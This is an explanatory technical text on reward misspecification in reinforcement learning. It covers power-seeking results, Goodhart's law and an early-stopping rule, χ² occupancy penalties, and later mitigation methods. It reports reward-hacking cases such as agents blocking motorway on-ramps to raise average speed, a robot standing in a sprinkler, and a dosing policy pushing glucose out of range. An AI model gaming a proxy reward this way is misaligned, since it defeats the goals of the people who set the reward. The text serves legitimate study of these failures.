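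Treating the count as a probability also raises a philosophical problem, because the count, like visit counts, depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose the designer's map divides room X into ten bays, each with its own reward, and the agent can stay in any of them. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution and γ is near 1, the probability that going right is optimal falls from 2/3 to 2/12, although the building hasn't changed. The theorem holds under both descriptions, so it gives no reason to base a prediction on one rather than the other. One could choose between them by finding out which differences affect the agent's real reward, but the prediction would then rest on evidence about that reward and no longer on symmetry alone.

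"Power" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use: what an agent can achieve for itself. An agent has more of it in the lobby than in room X, even if nobody else is in the building. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from other agents.

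### How a proxy reward moves the occupancy

Often the owner knows the reward used in training but suspects that it is slightly wrong. Such a reward is a proxy for the true one. Goodhart's law is the informal rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain how this happens by tracing an agent's occupancy measures through the polytope of feasible ones.

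Each reward gives a direction in the polytope along which return rises fastest. Part of a reward may have no effect on this direction because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. This part is exactly what potential-based shaping can add. Karwowski and colleagues remove it from two rewards and measure the angle between what remains. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

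The robot's polytope is a line segment, so a proxy that distinguishes between its policies points either in the same direction as the true reward or in the opposite direction. As the agent optimises the proxy, true return therefore either rises throughout or falls throughout. It can rise and then fall only if the polytope has at least two dimensions, which the earlier lever machine would have with a third lever. Suppose the true rewards for pulling the three levers are 0.6, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. Projected onto the plane of the polytope, the two reward vectors are about 34° apart.

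Training starts with the agent using the levers equally and follows the steepest increase in the proxy. The returns in this table are averages per pull.

| Stage | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 | Proxy return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| Lever 3 reaches zero | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.911 | 0.778 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

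Lever 3 is worthless under both rewards. The first stage of training mostly reduces pulls of that lever, so both returns rise. When its share reaches zero, the occupancies are at an edge of the polytope and can't go any further in the same direction. After that, the proxy return can increase only if pulls of lever 1 replace pulls of lever 2, and the two rewards rank those two levers in opposite order.

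In general, an agent that follows the steepest path meets one boundary after another, and at each one it may turn in a direction that lowers true return. At the first boundary, true return can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the boundary, which is about 11° for the levers. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. Late in training, the agent changes its behaviour a lot for small gains in the proxy, and these changes are the most likely to lower true return.

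### Stopping before true return falls

Suppose the owner can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend stopping at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ρᵢ₊₁ − ρᵢ‖ < sin θ ‖r₁‖.

Here J₁ is the proxy return, r₁ is the proxy reward with the irrelevant part removed, ρᵢ is the list of state–action occupancies for πᵢ, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line length. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance. Once it drops below the right side, stopping would give a higher return than continuing under at least one reward within the angle θ.

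With θ = 34.3° for the levers, the right side is 0.42. The left side is 0.75 in the first stage and 0.14 in the second, so the rule stops training exactly when lever 3 reaches zero, with a true return of 0.778. If the proxy had been perfectly correct, stopping there would have lost 0.089 of a possible return of 1. An owner who could limit the angle to 10° could let training run to the end.

Anyone implementing the rule should use this inequality rather than the one in the printed pseudocode, which is reversed and would stop the lever agent before its first step.

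Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true return rises and then falls as a proxy reward is optimised harder. They generated grids, random environments and tree-shaped environments, with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. For each environment, they blended two random reward functions in different proportions to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. They varied the strength of optimisation by making the policy more or less random. True return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The fall tended to be larger for more distant proxies and higher discount factors, while the number of states made no significant difference. Because the rewards were random, 19.3% is not an estimate of how often designers' proxies fail.

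The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but the average loss of true reward was about 10% in the random environments, 20% in the trees, between 29% and 41% in the ordinary grids, and 44% in grids with a cliff. The rule was given the correct angle θ in these experiments. If θ is too small, the agent may do as badly as one trained without the rule, and if θ is too large, training stops earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, and collecting more of these judgements when training reaches the point where the rule would stop.

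### Keeping the occupancy close to a trusted policy

An owner who can't estimate the angle may still have a policy that behaves acceptably. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call this the base policy in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy's.

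Let c be the correlation, which must be positive. Let G be the improvement in normalised proxy return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under that policy, and let G* be the same for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G* ≥ (1/c) [ G − √((1 − c²) χ²) ],

where χ² measures how far the new policy's state–action occupancies are from the base policy's:

χ² = Σₛ,ₐ (d(s, a) − d_base(s, a))² / d_base(s, a).

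The proof relies on return being linear in occupancy. When both rewards are measured in standard deviations, subtracting c times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with variance 1 − c² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the old occupancies to the new ones can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − c²) χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward.

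The bound is a reason to subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training. Developers who train language models on human ratings usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead. These changes are easier to calculate, but small ones can add up over a long run.

### Two policies at the top of the stairs

Suppose a robot sweeps a landing at the top of some stairs, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. At each time step it sweeps the left half, sweeps the right half or falls down the stairs, and once it falls it stays at the bottom. The base policy falls with probability 0.001 per time step and otherwise sweeps the two halves equally often. A lopsided policy has the same probability of falling but sweeps the left half 70% of the time when it doesn't fall. A careless policy sweeps the two halves equally often but falls with probability 0.02 per time step.

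The table's action column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old action probabilities, averaged over the new policy's discounted time. The last two columns compare state–action occupancies.

| Policy | Discounted time at the bottom | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lopsided | 9% | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.145 |
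| Careless | 66% | 0.014 | 1.01 | 4.07 |

A penalty on actions is about five times as large for the lopsided policy as for the careless one, partly because the careless robot spends most of its time at the bottom, where it has no choices left to penalise. Both occupancy penalties, KL and χ², rank the two policies correctly. χ² separates them more widely because it grows in proportion to how many times more often the agent visits a place than before, while KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio.

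With a correlation of 0.9, the bound guarantees that the lopsided policy has a higher true return if it raises the proxy by more than 0.17 standard deviations. The careless policy would have to raise it by more than 0.88.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe a similar case in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward penalises insulin use, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy. The two policies' action probabilities stay close, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that for every penalty in a broad family of action divergences, however it is scaled, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers true return.

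The two kinds of penalty are the same when γ = 0, because only the first action counts. Laidlaw and colleagues treat a chatbot's single response as this case. They expect the difference between the penalties to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, where each action affects the inputs the model receives next.

### Results in four environments

In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the occupancy ratios by training a second network to tell the new policy's steps from the base policy's. They tested the method on four tasks with known forms of reward hacking. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, and the unrestrained agent raised it by blocking motorway on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. In pandemic management, the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. The third task was insulin dosing.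 In the fourth, a robot on a small grid waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered.

The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better. Each penalty's figures come from the weight that worked best.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
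| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, state–action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty made the clearest difference in the glucose task, where it closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, while action penalties closed none of it. In the pandemic task, the same occupancy penalty closed only 11% of the gap. In the traffic task, its advantage over action penalties was small and depended on including actions in the occupancies, since penalties on state occupancies alone did either slightly or much worse than action penalties. In the tomato grid, the occupancy penalty beat training on the true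 reward, so training on the true reward can't have found the best policy.

Choosing the best weight for each penalty required measuring the true reward, which someone with only a proxy can't do. The theory gives a weight, the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − c²), but c also depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights than action penalties, so guessing the weight is less risky with occupancy penalties.

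A fifth experiment trained a language model, for which the two kinds of penalty coincide. The true reward was 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty.

### When the best policy is far from the base

The bound is not useful for policies that visit states the base policy never visits, because χ² is infinite for those policies. If the robot's base policy always went back from the workshop to the hall, the penalty would rule out the dock, the only place with a positive reward. Even without new states, the bound may not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a policy improves on the base policy in both true and proxy return, but the bound is not above zero for any policy.

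*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses these limits with max-min methods, which choose the policy with the best worst-case performance. These methods still depend on accurate estimates of the occupancy ratio, and their convergence analysis assumes that the ratio is bounded and that the model used to estimate the ratio can represent it exactly.

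*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) argues that often no weight on the penalty for diverging from the base policy is right. The weight has to be small enough for a good new policy to beat the base policy, and large enough for it to beat a policy that hacks the reward. Suppose the proxy returns are 5 for the base policy, 7 for the good policy and 12 for the hacking policy, and that the good policy diverges from the base by 2 and the hacking policy by 4. The good policy beats the base only if the weight is below 1, and beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 2.5.

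Opryshko and colleagues looked for a suitable weight in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. They checked whether any weight would rank policies already trained on the true reward above those trained on safe data or on the proxy. When the policies chose actions with probabilities that rose smoothly with the actions' Q-values, a suitable weight existed in all ten runs of one grid world and in no runs of the other three. When the policies took a random action 5% of the time and their best action otherwise, a suitable weight existed in at most six of the ten runs in any grid world.

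The test doesn't show what training with the penalty would have produced, since some fourth policy might have scored higher than all three and behaved well. But it does show a weakness of any penalty on distance alone, which is that a policy that found a better way to do the task can be as far from the base policy as one that found a way to cheat. Opryshko and colleagues propose judging each new piece of experience instead. Their agent forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from the experience, scores both forecasts by its current estimate of return, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In the same four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It needs initial data that contain no reward hacking, and it can't reject a hack to which the agent already assigns a high return.
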